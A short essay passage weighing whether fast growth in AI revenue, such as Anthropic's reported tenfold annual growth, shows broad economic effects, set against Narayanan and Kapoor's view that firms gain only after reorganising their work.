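The economic evidence is mostly sales figures. The AI Futures Project says that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, though it expects this to slow. Such rapid growth makes it unlikely that all of AI's economic effects are long delayed. But customers can spend a great deal on AI that writes code and answers questions while people still make the strategic decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that buying a tool is the easy part of adopting it, and that the larger gains come after firms reorganise their work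 and may take years to show up in their results.
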